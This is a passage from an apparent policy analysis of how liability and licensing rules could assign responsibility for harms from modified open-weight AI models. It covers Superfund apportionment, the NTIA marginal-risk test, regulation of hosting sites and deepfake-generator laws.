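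Hilbert's model for proving the shares is Superfund, the American law on cleaning up polluted land. As he describes it, each contributor owes its share and bears the burden of showing otherwise. Courts have been harsher, usually holding each polluter liable for the whole cost unless it can show a reasonable basis for dividing the harm. Two railroads showed one in *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway v. United States* (2009). The trial judge multiplied their share of the land (19%), the share of the time that the polluting business had used their land (45%) and the share of the contamination that came from the chemicals spilled there (about two thirds). He raised the result, about 6%, by half to allow for error, and the Supreme Court accepted the resulting 9%.

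Pollution at a Superfund site can sometimes be divided by acreage, but harm from a base model and an add-on that is useless without it can't. A developer would therefore probably fail to prove its share and have to pay for everything. Under Superfund, the remaining parties can also end up paying for polluters who have vanished, as a base developer would for an anonymous modifier. Hilbert suggests that adequate warnings could shift responsibility for open models toward deployers and users. That shift would do little for the victim of a deepfake, who never downloaded the model or saw the warning.

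| Rule | Who answers for a cheaply modified copy |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | the base developer, for catastrophic harm |
| Future of Life Institute, strict liability | every frontier developer in the chain, but not a small modifier |
| Future of Life Institute, product liability | the base developer, with distributors and deployers whose acts were a proximate cause |
| Hilbert | each party by its share, with the burden of proof on each |
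| Hacker and Holweg | the modifier, if the base model lacked the harmful ability |

### Responsibility and control

Many supporters of open models think that these rules ask developers to answer for things they cannot control. Buytaert (2026) makes this case well in *Responsibility follows control*. He founded Drupal, free software that anyone can use to run a website, including a fraudulent one. The project answers for how it handles security flaws, and the fraudster answers for the fraud. He argues that a model's developer should likewise answer for testing and release, a product's builder for what the product can reach, and a user for deliberate misuse. He compares this with road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars each have their own rules.

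AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that making developers liable for other people's modifications favors closed companies, which can monitor their users. By then, developers had published more than 160,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama, too many for any company to inspect.

The argument is persuasive about conduct after release but weaker about the release itself, which the developer controls completely. Buytaert accepts this, and calls the irreversibility of a release the strongest argument for restricting one. He would let a government block a release if there were clear evidence that the model would make catastrophe much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By catastrophe he means mass casualties or something comparable, not ordinary fraud and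 abuse, so deepfakes would never meet his test. In July 2026 he wrote that he had seen no public evidence of an open model that met it, though he thought it was a matter of time.

The same comparison with existing tools runs through the NTIA report, which counted a risk of open weights as "marginal" only if it met three conditions:

- it is greater for open models than for closed ones
- it is greater for these large models than for other technology, such as search engines or smaller models
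- it goes beyond the risk from open models already in circulation

On that basis the agency concluded in July 2024 that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, but acknowledged that the evidence for a restriction might appear only after the dangerous model was public. Its mandate required it to leave out models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, though it recognized that size is a poor guide to what an image model can do.

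The last condition makes sense for a single decision, because blocking a model that adds nothing new achieves nothing. Over many releases, it has the same weakness as the replacement argument. Suppose each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by 4 points over the previous one, and the regulator considers 10 points material. No release meets the threshold, but after ten releases the chance has risen by 40 points. A regulator could avoid this by comparing every release with the models available on a fixed date as well as with the latest rival.

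Later writers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same lack of evidence. AI Frontiers argued in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, and that restrictions should wait for confident evidence. Özcan and colleagues want developers to demonstrate safety before an open release, with stricter conditions for more capable models. The biology results since then count somewhat against the claim of negligible advantage, at least on written tasks. They concern hosted models, but they matter for open models too, because open models follow hosted ones with a delay of 5 to 22 months, according to a 2024 estimate cited by Özcan and colleagues.

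### What a suspension achieves after release

Suspending a developer's license does not affect the copies of its model that people already have. The developer could lose its hosted version, but that mostly hurts honest customers, since attackers can use their own copies.

The suspension does affect the next release. If a successor would raise the modified model's success rate in the worked example from 60% to 75%, holding it back prevents that 15-point increase but does not reduce the existing 60%. A new license condition may be enough to prevent the increase. The regulator could require the developer to test the next model by adversarially fine-tuning it before publication, let outsiders repeat the test, and publish the model in stages. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists further options, such as requiring the original developer to monitor modifications and revoke access.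 Those work only if the modification takes place on the developer's own servers.

For the copies already in circulation, the regulator would do better to turn to the sites that host them. According to 10a Labs, three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged models, so action against a few distributors would affect far more copies than action against the many people who strip the safeguards. Hosting sites can block uploads, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child abuse imagery. But one of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, and its models survive elsewhere. Across the whole period, 38% of the modified models were derived from Chinese models, which an American license would not cover.

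Legislators have also begun to regulate the people who make and run abusive tools. In 2026, England and Wales made it a crime to create or distribute a generator intended for child abuse images, and created a parallel offense for generators of intimate images. Minnesota forbids operators of websites and other services to let users digitally undress an identifiable person. These laws don't apply to a general-purpose base model unless someone intends it for abuse or offers it as such a service, which is close to what Buytaert wants. Their weakness is that the modifier can be hard to find. Methods for tracing a derivative to its parent model exist, but Mai and colleagues call them nascent, and someone trying to avoid detection may be able to defeat them.

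### The three tests applied

If image models needed a license and the trigger counted sexual deepfakes as harm, the result of the but-for test would depend on the baseline. A review would probably open if the baseline were a world without AI, because most people who make these images could not make them by hand. If the baseline included other open image models, the replacement argument would block nearly every review.

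Under the loose reading of "substantial factor," every deepfake made with a modified model would trigger a review, because the base model generates the image and the add-on only steers it. One release can lead to thousands of such images, so the regulator should open a single review per release, and only once the number of victims reaches a set minimum.

Under a material uplift test, the regulator would need to estimate how much the model added to the harm, which nobody can lawfully measure by experiment. It could use the growth in the number of tools and victims after a release such as Flux, but timing alone would leave the cause uncertain.

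No public source identifies a victim whose injury has been traced to a modified language model, so neither the but-for test nor the substantial-factor test would open a review on that evidence. A material-uplift test could, but the regulator would have to evaluate the model with the modifications attackers are likely to make, before the developer publishes the weights.
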